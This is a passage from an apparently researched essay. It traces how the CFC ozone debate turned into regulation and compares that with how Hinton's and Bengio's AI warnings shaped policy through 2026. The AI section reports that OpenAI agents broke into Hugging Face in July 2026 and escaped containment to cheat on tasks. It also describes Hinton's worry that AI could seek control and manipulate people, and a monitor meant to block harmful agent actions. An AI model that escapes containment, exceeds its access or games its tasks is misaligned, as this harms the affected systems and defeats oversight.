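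Lovelock did not change his mind when Rowland and Molina published their answer. He thought they were campaigning with "missionary" zeal and called for a "bit of British caution". He found only later that his 1973 remark was completely wrong. In a recorded interview, he says his measurements "started the ozone war", although he considers his discovery of a natural gas that helps clouds form far more important.

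Lovelock's opinions seem to have had very little influence on the ozone debate, although his instrument had a great deal. His change of mind is hard to connect with any policy. American agencies acted against aerosols despite his call for caution, and the later rules followed evidence that other people had collected in Antarctica.

### The aerosol ban

The United States used about half of the world's CFCs, and about two-thirds of that went into spray cans, so American aerosols accounted for roughly a third of world consumption. Most people could give them up without much trouble. When defenders of CFCs pointed out how safe the chemicals were to use, Molina replied that he had never heard of anyone swallowing a roll-on deodorant.

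In a 1975 report held by NASA, a federal task force called CFCs "a legitimate cause for concern" and concluded that the government would have to restrict them unless new evidence removed the concern. Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays that June, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and other companies followed.

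The federal government was waiting for the National Academy of Sciences to finish its own report. The report was nearly done in April 1976 when Rowland and Molina gave the Academy a reason to stop work on it. They had realised that chlorine monoxide could combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, a compound they had assumed was too rare to matter. Chlorine cannot attack ozone while bound in this compound, so the eventual ozone loss might be smaller than they had predicted. Brooks says that defenders of CFCs suggested the idea, but Rowland and Molina say they raised it themselves.

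Rowland announced that his estimates had been 20% to 30% too pessimistic, based on a new result he had not properly checked. Two months later he found a mistake in it. By then *The Observer* had reported that the aerosol scare might be over, and the Academy had postponed its report by about six months. Rowland never withdrew his warning, but even this brief downward revision delayed policy, probably because he was the best-known critic of CFCs.

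The Academy released two volumes on 13 September 1976, according to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977). Rowland summed up one as "yes" and the other as "but". The next day, *The New York Times* reported that the Academy recommended a curb on aerosols, while *The Washington Post* reported that it opposed a ban. Later histories also differ, with Lawrence Hall of Science describing the advice as a call for prompt action and NJIT as a recommendation to postpone regulation.

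In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a request from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to ban aerosol sprays, because it thought the evidence was too weak. It granted the request in November 1976, according to Resources for the Future's *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out in October 1976, and the federal ban on non-essential aerosols came into force in 1978. By then customers had been boycotting the sprays, and almost every American company had switched to other propellants.

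Brooks concludes from Rowland's career that science isn't enough and only a disaster will make politicians act. The aerosol ban is a good counterexample, because it came before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. But the ban was cheap, and most other countries still refused to copy it. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands were among the exceptions.

### Why the danger seemed to shrink

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its rules from aerosols to other uses of CFCs and eventually to ban them. Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that the agency was responding to a 1979 Academy report, which had more than doubled the previous forecast of ozone loss. The next two reports lowered the forecast, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered*.

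| Academy report | Forecast of eventual ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 6% to 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The estimates fell partly because scientists were building more realistic models. The early models had changed only the amount of CFCs, but carbon dioxide and methane were increasing too. Some of the new models predicted that ozone would increase in the lower atmosphere and offset part of the loss higher up. The titles of the Academy's reports also became less alarming. Its research arm, the National Research Council, wrote *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) at the EPA's request, and the title of the 1984 successor used "changes" instead of "reduction".

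Measurements were also reassuring. A 1981 industry paper, now in the files of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gave three estimates of how ozone had changed between 1970 and 1979. Researchers at Wisconsin, Princeton and DuPont found increases of 0.8%, 1.7% and 1.0% respectively, all small enough to be consistent with no change.

These numbers mattered because Congress had told the EPA in 1977 to rely on the Academy for scientific advice, according to another industry paper in UNEP (1985). An official who wanted strict rules could not simply choose a more worrying forecast. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for a new chemical while the old one remained legal.

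The falling estimates cannot explain the whole delay. President Reagan's administration, which disliked new regulation, took office in January 1981, when the Academy's latest estimate was still 16.5%. The later reports probably gave officials a respectable reason for doing what they already preferred. Even the 2% to 4% loss in the new forecasts would cause 24,000 to 120,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. That range is based on the Academy's 1982 estimate, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986), of 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases a year for each 1% loss of ozone.

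### The hole over Antarctica

Joseph Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since 1957. The October average was 300 to 320 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone overhead) in the 1960s, but by 1984 it had fallen below 200. The team at first distrusted its instruments because NASA had reported nothing unusual from its satellite measurements. The satellite had recorded the low values, but its software had set them aside as possible errors.

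Farman published the figures in May 1985 and suggested that CFCs were responsible. The satellite team then re-examined its data and found that the hole covered an area larger than the United States. The Academy had just predicted a loss of 2% to 4% over a century, but October ozone over Halley Bay had already fallen by more than a third in about a decade.

The models had left out chemical reactions on ice. In winter the air over Antarctica becomes so cold, about −85°C, that thin ice clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere. Chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride react on the surface of the ice. Neither compound attacks ozone, but their reaction releases chlorine in a form that begins destroying it when sunlight returns in spring.

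When somebody asked Rowland in 1975 what could make ozone loss worse, he named this reaction. He and Molina tried it in the laboratory the following year, but each measurement took five minutes, too long to show how fast the chemicals were reacting. In 1984 Rowland and Haruo Sato repeated the experiment with a faster instrument, and the chlorine nitrate was gone within a second. Adding the reaction to a model raised the forecast ozone loss from 4% to 32%. Chlorine nitrate, which had reassured Rowland in 1976, was part of the reason for the hole.

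In 1985 nobody knew whether chlorine was destroying the ozone over Antarctica, and many meteorologists thought changing winds were causing the loss. To find out, pilots flew instruments over the region from southern Chile. On 23 August 1987 the instruments recorded high levels of chlorine monoxide but almost no loss of ozone. By 16 September chlorine monoxide was still high, and two-thirds of the ozone had gone. These measurements persuaded nearly all atmospheric scientists that chlorine was responsible.

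### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont's first shift

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day the proof emerged that CFCs caused the ozone hole, which was too late for the proof to explain the treaty. Farman's discovery of the hole, published in May 1985, came early enough to have influenced it. Two months before he published, governments had met in Vienna and agreed only to co-operate on research and adopt unspecified policies. By the spring of 1986, environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and the head of the EPA was saying that society could not risk continuing to experiment with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the word "hole" alarmed people in a way that a declining trend could not have.

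As late as 11 June 1986, a manufacturers' representative told a Senate hearing that more regulation was unjustified. That month two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence for the company. They used models much like those in a 1985 international report, but they also knew from industry records that CFC sales for refrigerators, car air-conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost American aerosol sales. Almost every scenario in which production kept growing led to significant ozone loss. They recommended holding production at its current level, senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

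A freeze would not have stopped CFCs from building up. EPA officials said that stopping the buildup would take an immediate cut of 85%, and a simple calculation shows why. If the air holds 15 years' worth of CFCs at the current rate of release and the average molecule survives for 100 years, sunlight destroys about one-hundredth of the total each year, which equals 15% of a year's releases. Any releases above that level add to the total.

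The EPA wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The Protocol required industrial countries to halve production by 2000. DuPont supported it partly because American law might otherwise have required deeper cuts. European manufacturers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough with substitutes, and they accepted only limits that would let their output keep growing for a time.

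DuPont's first shift probably made a treaty easier to reach. Industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, so other manufacturers could hardly claim that nothing could replace CFCs. The State Department set out its principles for the treaty that November, weeks after the company's announcement. But the EPA had wanted cuts before DuPont changed its position, and Senator John Chafee had introduced bills to restrict CFCs in the United States. When Chafee asked the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, whether the bills had helped him get a strong treaty, Benedick said they had.

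Luck also helped. A small rotating committee of environment ministers prepared the European position. Britain, which opposed strict limits, was off the committee for part of the negotiations, so the other members could support them.

### Nine days in March 1988

In February 1988 three senators wrote to DuPont, reminding it of its old promise. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused early in March, saying the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than 100 scientists, announced its findings. On 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out of the most damaging CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

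The panel confirmed that chlorine compounds, especially CFCs, were causing the Antarctic hole. It also found that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969, and by up to 6% in winter. Earlier studies had missed this because statisticians assumed that any loss would be the same all year. Neil Harris, one of Rowland's students, analyzed each calendar month separately in the long record from Arosa, Switzerland, and found that the winter months had less ozone after 1970 than before. The panel then found the same pattern at every long-running station north of 30 degrees.

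DuPont now calculated that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if governments made the Protocol's full cuts five years early. Its statement gave no date for stopping production, but officials hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years. The company sold about $600 million of CFCs a year and supplied about a quarter of the world's total.

### Persuasion or profit?

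To support DuPont's claim that it had simply followed the science, one manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects all week. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, also emphasises the science, but he credits an "epistemic community", in this case a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries. They collected the evidence, explained it to governments and manufacturers, and sometimes took control of the channels through which policy was made. By winning over the United States and DuPont, they changed the choices facing every other government and company. Haas relied on more than 35 interviews and on State Department and UNEP files.

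Maxwell and Briscoe's commercial explanation is that few companies had the skill and capital to make the substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12.

The threat of American regulation was the new factor when DuPont moved in 1986. Profit alone does not explain the timing, because CFCs had been earning little since the late 1970s and the company already knew of possible substitutes when it stopped paying for research on them. American manufacturers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European ones kept selling. DuPont did not want that to happen again, and a treaty would bind its rivals as well. Haas's network explains less about the timing, because scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole. It helps explain how the warning reached DuPont's management, since the company had hired McFarland,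 an atmospheric scientist, a few years earlier.

Persuasion explains DuPont's reversal in March 1988 much better. The company had the same commercial reasons to leave the CFC business when Heckert refused as it had three weeks later, and he had already received the senators' letter. The important new event was the publication of the panel's report. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so DuPont's managers had someone they trusted to vouch for the report. He must also have known roughly what its findings would be before Heckert refused, although he may not have been free to tell DuPont. If he did tell the managers, the findings alone had not been enough, and publication changed their minds.

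DuPont's officials recognised that the report also made stricter rules much more likely. Because the evidence and the threat of regulation arrived together, it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the company's decision. One vice-president argued that competitors would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont waited, and he wanted the company to get most of the public credit. DuPont could decide to abandon a major product in only nine days because it had been moving towards substitutes since 1986, and an executive at its British rival ICI did not regard the announcement as a major change.

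European manufacturers could read the same research as their American competitors, and Maxwell and Briscoe believe they had the same long-term interest in selling substitutes. Yet Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as sceptical and obstructive even after the Protocol. The clearest difference is that European companies had kept their aerosol business and did not face an agency like the EPA preparing new rules at home. This supports Maxwell and Briscoe's emphasis on regulation, although Haas could reply that the scientists had better access to American companies.

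DuPont's later conduct suggests that it still cared about profit. Some of its substitutes, called HCFCs, also contained chlorine and destroyed ozone, though much less than CFCs did. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, DuPont warned Congress that no other technology was ready for every use. By 1991 it had accepted limits on the worst HCFCs. That year it also cited new Arctic measurements and urged the EPA to end CFC production sooner. This was sound environmental advice, and it would also have helped DuPont sell the replacements.

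### From half to zero

DuPont's announcement weakened the practical case against a full phase-out. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called it "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available, and a Senate aide said that CFCs were finished. The announcement's effect on the timetable is harder to judge, because governments also had the Trends Panel's findings, and Thomas cited new science when he called for a total ban that September.

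The British government also changed its position. Rowland believed this happened the night Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, learned at a meeting that the damage would last for a century or more. But he gave this account more than ten years later, and ministers had other reasons to change their position, including the panel's report and growing public concern.

Governments meeting in London in June 1990 agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Developing countries objected that they had not caused the problem, since industrial countries used more than 80% of all CFCs. Richer countries therefore set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Two years later, in Copenhagen, governments brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to the end of 1995.

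The transition was easier and less profitable than DuPont had expected. Many electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or found ways to avoid cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvents. Congress also taxed some of the extra profits that manufacturers could make from scarce CFCs. By 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty controls, and only about 15% of the old uses had switched to other fluorine-based chemicals. Because CFCs last so long, Andersen and colleagues expect the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to return to their 1980 level only around the middle of this century.

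## AI pioneers since 2023: attention, institutions and money

When Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning about AI in 2023, they were predicting what future systems might do from how quickly existing ones had improved. They had no measurement comparable to the ozone loss that scientists had recorded before DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. Since then both men have addressed legislators and diplomats. Governments have opened AI safety institutes, chosen Bengio to chair an international report and promised a large sum to his non-profit. Binding limits on AI companies that resulted from either man's change of mind are much harder to find.

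### Hinton's argument about digital learning

Hinton spent decades building neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, loosely as a brain does. He long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In a CBS interview in late March 2023, he said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to be 20 to 50 years away, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He was still working at Google when he said this, five weeks before his departure in May, which newspapers treated as the moment he changed his mind.

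Two things had impressed him. Language models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain, yet by his estimate they knew a thousand times as much as a person, so their way of learning might be better than the brain's. Digital systems can also share what they learn, because engineers can run exact copies of a model on many computers. Suppose N copies each read a different text. Each copy works out a small change, Δw, to every connection strength that would have improved its own predictions. The computers average these changes, and every copy applies the result:

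new strengths = old strengths + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N

Copies of a large model can share what they learn by exchanging billions of numbers at a time, so each of 1,000 copies can learn from 1,000 texts after reading only one. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. A physicist has to explain quantum mechanics in sentences, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about 100 bits.

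This explains how an AI system could come to know more than any human, but not why it would be dangerous. Hinton saw a danger because he expected somebody to let AI systems set their own intermediate goals, and they might then seek control, which is useful for almost any goal. A system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli might also manipulate people into doing what it could not do itself.

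The claim about shared learning was well supported, since engineers had trained models this way for years. Other experts could see the same evidence, and Hinton's reversal mostly reflects his surprise at the results. The claim about control was a conjecture in 2023. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio later told the UN Security Council that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks they had been assigned. If so, they sought access as a means to another end, which is the pattern Hinton described, though on a much smaller scale than the takeover he fears.

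Leaving Google was a statement against interest, but it required a fairly small sacrifice from Hinton. He was 75, gave his age as one of his reasons, and said he did not think the company had done anything wrong. He probably lost more by casting doubt on the value of his life's work than by giving up the job.

### Bengio on his own motivated reasoning

Bengio used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk from AI was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. In an open letter to AI researchers, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he explained that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he realised that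 AI was much more advanced than he had assumed and that researchers still did not know how to control what they were building.

Bengio's memory of the order of events is probably reliable. He wrote the letter almost four years after ChatGPT's release to persuade employees of the leading AI companies to resign, which gave him a reason to tell a compelling story about changing his mind. But he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development in March 2023, within four months of the event he describes, and that August he published a blog post about how hard researchers find it to accept that their own work may be dangerous.

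If Bengio's account is right, the confidence of other AI builders is weak evidence of safety, because some of them would be confident whether or not AI was safe. The same doubt now applies to Bengio, who has devoted his career and an organisation to the danger and would find it painful to learn he was wrong. Evidence that outsiders can check, such as independent investigations of the 2026 incidents, is the best protection against motivated reasoning on either side.

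Bengio addressed the letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". The vaccine experiments suggest that it makes sense for a convert to address such colleagues. He didn't condemn those who stay, and he accepted that they have access to information and resources the public lacks, but he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough. He was also asking for something less effective than the gene-splicing moratorium of 1974, because the signers of the moratorium letter included the people who supplied the key materials, whereas an AI company can replace an engineer who leaves.

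### Bletchley Park, the safety institutes and the international report

The British government announced an initial £100 million for an AI taskforce on 24 April 2023, a week before Hinton left Google, so his resignation cannot explain the funding. Bengio had already signed the pause letter, which could have influenced the decision, but OpenAI had also just released GPT-4, and ministers wanted to build a domestic AI industry as well as make AI safe.

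The pioneers are more likely to have influenced what the taskforce did. Officials first described its job as helping Britain to build and adopt safe AI. By September it was concentrating on the dangers of the most advanced models, and Bengio had joined its advisory board. During those months, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed in May. Sunak said the government was looking at the issue very carefully, and in June he announced an international summit. The professors and the companies were giving him much the same warning, so it is difficult to say which of them persuaded him.

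At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own that week. Japan, Singapore and Canada later followed. The institutes study dangerous abilities and test new models, usually with the companies' voluntary co-operation, but they cannot forbid a release. In February 2026, Hinton told a Canadian Senate committee (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026) that the Bletchley meeting was good and that Sunak's government then chose not to regulate. It did spend about £100 million on what he considers one of the best safety research groups in the world.

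The British and American governments had set up their institutes without fixing their purpose in law, so later governments could easily change it. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes survived, but they were now pursuing the priorities of new governments.

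The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. Britain chose Bengio to chair it, and about 100 experts contributed, with advice from people nominated by 30 countries. They published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Bengio's scientific standing made him an obvious candidate. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) describes him as the most cited living scientist. His change of mind probably also helped him get the post, because a government that wanted a report on AI's dangers would hardly have chosen somebody who still thought those dangers were remote.

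The report reviews the evidence but doesn't recommend policies. That makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it, but it also makes the report's influence harder to trace, because an official could use it to justify either strict licensing or another year of research.

### What legislators did with the warnings

Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he wanted the hearing to lead to "real laws, enforceable laws". He thought the two parties were starting to agree on some ideas, including independent testing and licences for companies doing high-risk work (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript: Senate hearing on principles for AI regulation*). Another senator asked, "will Congress actually do anything?" (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*). Three years later, Congress still had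 no consensus on AI, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026).

State politicians found the pioneers useful too. When a California AI safety bill was on its way to the governor in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office advertised the support of Hinton and Bengio, calling them the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Wiener had already written the bill, so this is weak evidence that either of them changed his mind, and their names were more useful for persuading his colleagues. The governor vetoed the bill.

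At the February 2026 hearing, Canadian senator Sharon Burey, who is also a physician, gave a more personal account of Hinton's influence. She said she had first heard of him ten years earlier, when her son sent her an article about his predictions for radiologists. She said it "forced some necessary conversations" and helped her begin to prepare for a very different world. Hinton had predicted in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary, but he told the committee that this had not happened. Hospitals did adopt AI, but they also began interpreting many more images. The forecast that led Burey to take AI seriously was therefore wrong, and Hinton had made it long before his reversal.

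Senator Bernie Sanders has worked with Hinton more closely than most American politicians. The two spoke at Georgetown University in November 2025 about unemployment and the lack of AI regulation (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). Sanders then invited Hinton to brief senators privately on 16 September 2026, along with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

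Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Sanders, in a letter to colleagues explaining the reasons for the briefing, cited the enormous attention AI had been getting and pointed to the resignation post by Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher. Hinton was one of the experts Sanders called on to explain a problem that somebody else had put on the agenda. Explaining to alarmed senators what they should be alarmed about is still a form of influence, though a different one from causing their alarm.

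At the briefing, Hinton proposed a law requiring developers to build shutdown mechanisms into advanced models, according to HuffPost Greece (2026). Senator Rand Paul objected that it might hold back innovation. Hinton said afterwards that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits. A week later, Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026). Sanders had already introduced legislation in August to pause AI development, so the timing alone doesn't show that the briefing led to the bill.

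Hinton has much less access to the White House. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" two days before the Senate briefing. In October, Hinton called him a "corrupt, senile felon", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026). Remarks like this may do Hinton little harm among people who already agree with him, but they give Trump's allies in Congress an easy reason to treat the warning as partisan. The scientists who reversed their views on gene-splicing and mirror bacteria needed to convince only funding agencies and mostly avoided this problem.

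### The Security Council and the Dublin summit

Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He asked for governments to license the most advanced AI systems, for developers to prove to independent experts that a system was safe before training or releasing it, and for companies to carry liability insurance and report all security incidents. These requests were much more specific than the general alarm of 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke to the Council, and Bengio described their speeches as very similar to his, so it would be hard to credit any Council action to one speaker.

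Hinton had a comparable opportunity in Dublin on 13 November, when the leaders of the 27 EU countries held their first dedicated discussion of AI. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) listed safety, cybersecurity and employment among the subjects for his part of the meeting. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, was there to discuss Europe's place in the industry. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) confirms that both men took part. Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if it failed to control AI (Burne, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, 2026).

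The leaders' announcements were closer to Mensch's interests than to Hinton's. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she expected to raise about €30 billion for seven AI "gigafactories". She estimated that Europe's wider technological ambitions would need at least €500 billion. On safety, António Costa, the president of the European Council, stressed supervision and international co-operation and said the leaders would return to AI in February 2027.

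Planning for the meeting had also begun before the alarm of September. Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year* attributed the plan to economic pressure and a growing belief that AI mattered for national security and geopolitical influence. Hinton reached one of the most powerful audiences in Europe, but its members had come mainly to discuss how to catch up in AI.

### The money for LawZero

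The clearest material result of either man's reversal is LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montreal. It began with about US$30 million from private donors. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced joint funding of CAN$300 million (about US$216 million) for LawZero. The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026) gives the figure as "up to" CAN$300 million, so LawZero may receive less. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

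LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI. Most companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio wants a system that only predicts and explains, and that can therefore supervise agents without having goals of its own. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and would block it if

P(harm | action) > t

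where t is the highest risk that people are prepared to accept. The threshold has to be extremely low because agents act so often. If t were one in a million and agents took ten million actions a day, each just below the limit, the system would still allow about ten harmful actions a day. It would also have to recognise harm that an agent was trying to hide. Nobody yet knows whether a system capable of that would remain a disinterested observer, which is a good reason to pay for the research.

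Without Bengio's reversal, Canada and Germany would have had no LawZero to fund. They might still have spent money on safe AI, and Canada had been funding his research long before 2023. Its 2017 national AI strategy supported institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, and Bengio led the one in Montreal. Canada and Germany were also looking for AI projects to work on together, and both would like to depend less on American companies. His reversal probably had more effect on what the money was for than on whether Canada would support him.

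### LeCun and the critics of the warnings

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who has been the most prominent expert to dispute their warnings. LeCun called the idea that AI might threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023 and told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that it was "complete B.S." He argues that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. He also says researchers should have at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they worry about controlling one smarter than people. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they build it, as they did with jet engines. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to start a company that would build AI on different principles.

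The prize committee chose these three men years before two of them changed their minds, so they are a fairer sample than people who became known for changing their minds. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the reversals of two builders who saw the same evidence raised a listener's estimate of serious danger from 10% to 64%. Suppose a third builder who saw that evidence would follow with probability 0.80 if the danger is real and 0.50 if it is not. His refusal would multiply the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 0.4, and lower the estimate to about 42%. LeCun's disagreement should therefore count for quite a lot, though less if his work for Meta, and now for his own company, would have kept him optimistic anyway.

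LeCun's argument about the limits of language models has also become less reassuring. A system may understand the world worse than a cat does and still break into a company's computers, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026. He could rightly reply that this is a serious security problem but still far from a machine taking over the world. But policymakers do not have to wait for the three prize-winners to agree about superintelligence before setting policy on incident reporting or testing.

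Other critics think the warnings make AI seem more powerful than it is, which helps the companies that sell it. Tech Policy Press' *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* objects that speculation about the technology is influencing public spending, and cites the EU's plan to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years despite the environmental damage. The Dublin meeting partly supports this view, because the leaders heard Hinton's warning and then announced plans to build more AI, though they had strong commercial and military reasons to do so anyway. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but said many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He has also pointed out that a slowdown would cost the companies money.

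Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, objected in 2023 that Hinton had said little when colleagues such as Timnit Gebru risked their jobs to speak out about harms AI was already causing. Hinton replied that their concerns were less serious than the possibility of machines taking over. That was a poor answer to people worried about discrimination and surveillance, which are serious whether or not something worse happens later.

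His more recent testimony is harder to fault on these grounds. He told the Canadian senators about surveillance, online fraud and chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and called election interference and unemployment the most urgent problems. There is also some evidence that talk of extinction does not make people worry less about other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people, in which reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about bias or misinformation. However, governments have to divide up money and staff, and Britain did drop bias from its institute's work. It did so while turning towards national security, a shift the pioneers had not asked for.

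### Other explanations for the policies of 2026

Hinton and Bengio had been warning about loss of control for more than three years when Congress suddenly became alarmed in September 2026. Their message had changed much less than events had, so it cannot by itself explain the timing. Similarly, Edward Teller's long campaign for the hydrogen bomb cannot by itself explain why Truman approved the bomb when he did. The table gives the most plausible causes of five policy events.

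| Event | Date in 2026 | Most likely prompt | Part played by the pioneers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework for early access to AI models | June | National security | No known part |
| Sanders's private Senate briefing | 16 September | Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face breach | Hinton spoke |
| Canadian and German money for LawZero | 16 September | Safety, and co-operation between the two countries | Bengio founded LawZero |
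| Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | 30 September | Hugging Face breach | No known part |
| EU leaders' meeting on AI | 13 November | Competitiveness and security | Hinton spoke |

The breach had the most obvious effect on Congress. Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026), and the incident dominated the hearing on 30 September. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, used the hearing to propose that developers pay for damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also reports that the senators disagreed about whether slowing down would let China take the lead. A breach gives senators a victim, a company to question and existing law to apply, none of which Hinton's argument about digital minds provides.

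Warnings from inside the companies came next. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) linked the mood in Congress to what Anthropic insiders had said that week, and quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". A few days later, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In the same period, Amodei called for a slowdown in advanced AI development, with support from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk. When von der Leyen invited the largest AI companies to talks on 16 September, she said she wanted to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as The Korea Times reported. Her wording is good evidence that she was responding at least partly to the companies.

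The pioneers' years of warnings about loss of control may still have influenced officials, who might otherwise have treated the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary hack. Bengio immediately encouraged the more alarming interpretation, and in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) he described the recent incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Some of the insiders who spoke out had also learned the field from his and Hinton's work. This kind of influence is plausible but leaves little evidence. A good test would be whether officials who had met either man before July reacted to the breach differently from those who had not.

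National security explains the American access framework better than any of these warnings does. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls, a national security power, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Both actions came before the Hugging Face breach and the September resignations. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) shows that the president whose administration took them was dismissive of the warnings.

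The framework still comes closer than anything Congress has passed to the pre-release approval that Hinton called for in October. The administration has refused to disclose how the framework works, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials are testing for the loss of control that worries Hinton and Bengio or only for what a foreign enemy could do with the models.

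## Reversals that changed little

Some famous experts have had even less effect on policy than Hinton and Bengio. Norbert Wiener refused to help missile builders in 1947, and Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that computers should never do certain human jobs. In 1995 Hans Bethe asked scientists to stop developing nuclear weapons. Bill Joy proposed in 2000 that researchers give up some technologies, and in 2012 Richard Muller announced that he no longer doubted climate change. The press covered all five, so a lack of publicity cannot explain their small effect.

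### Norbert Wiener's refusal

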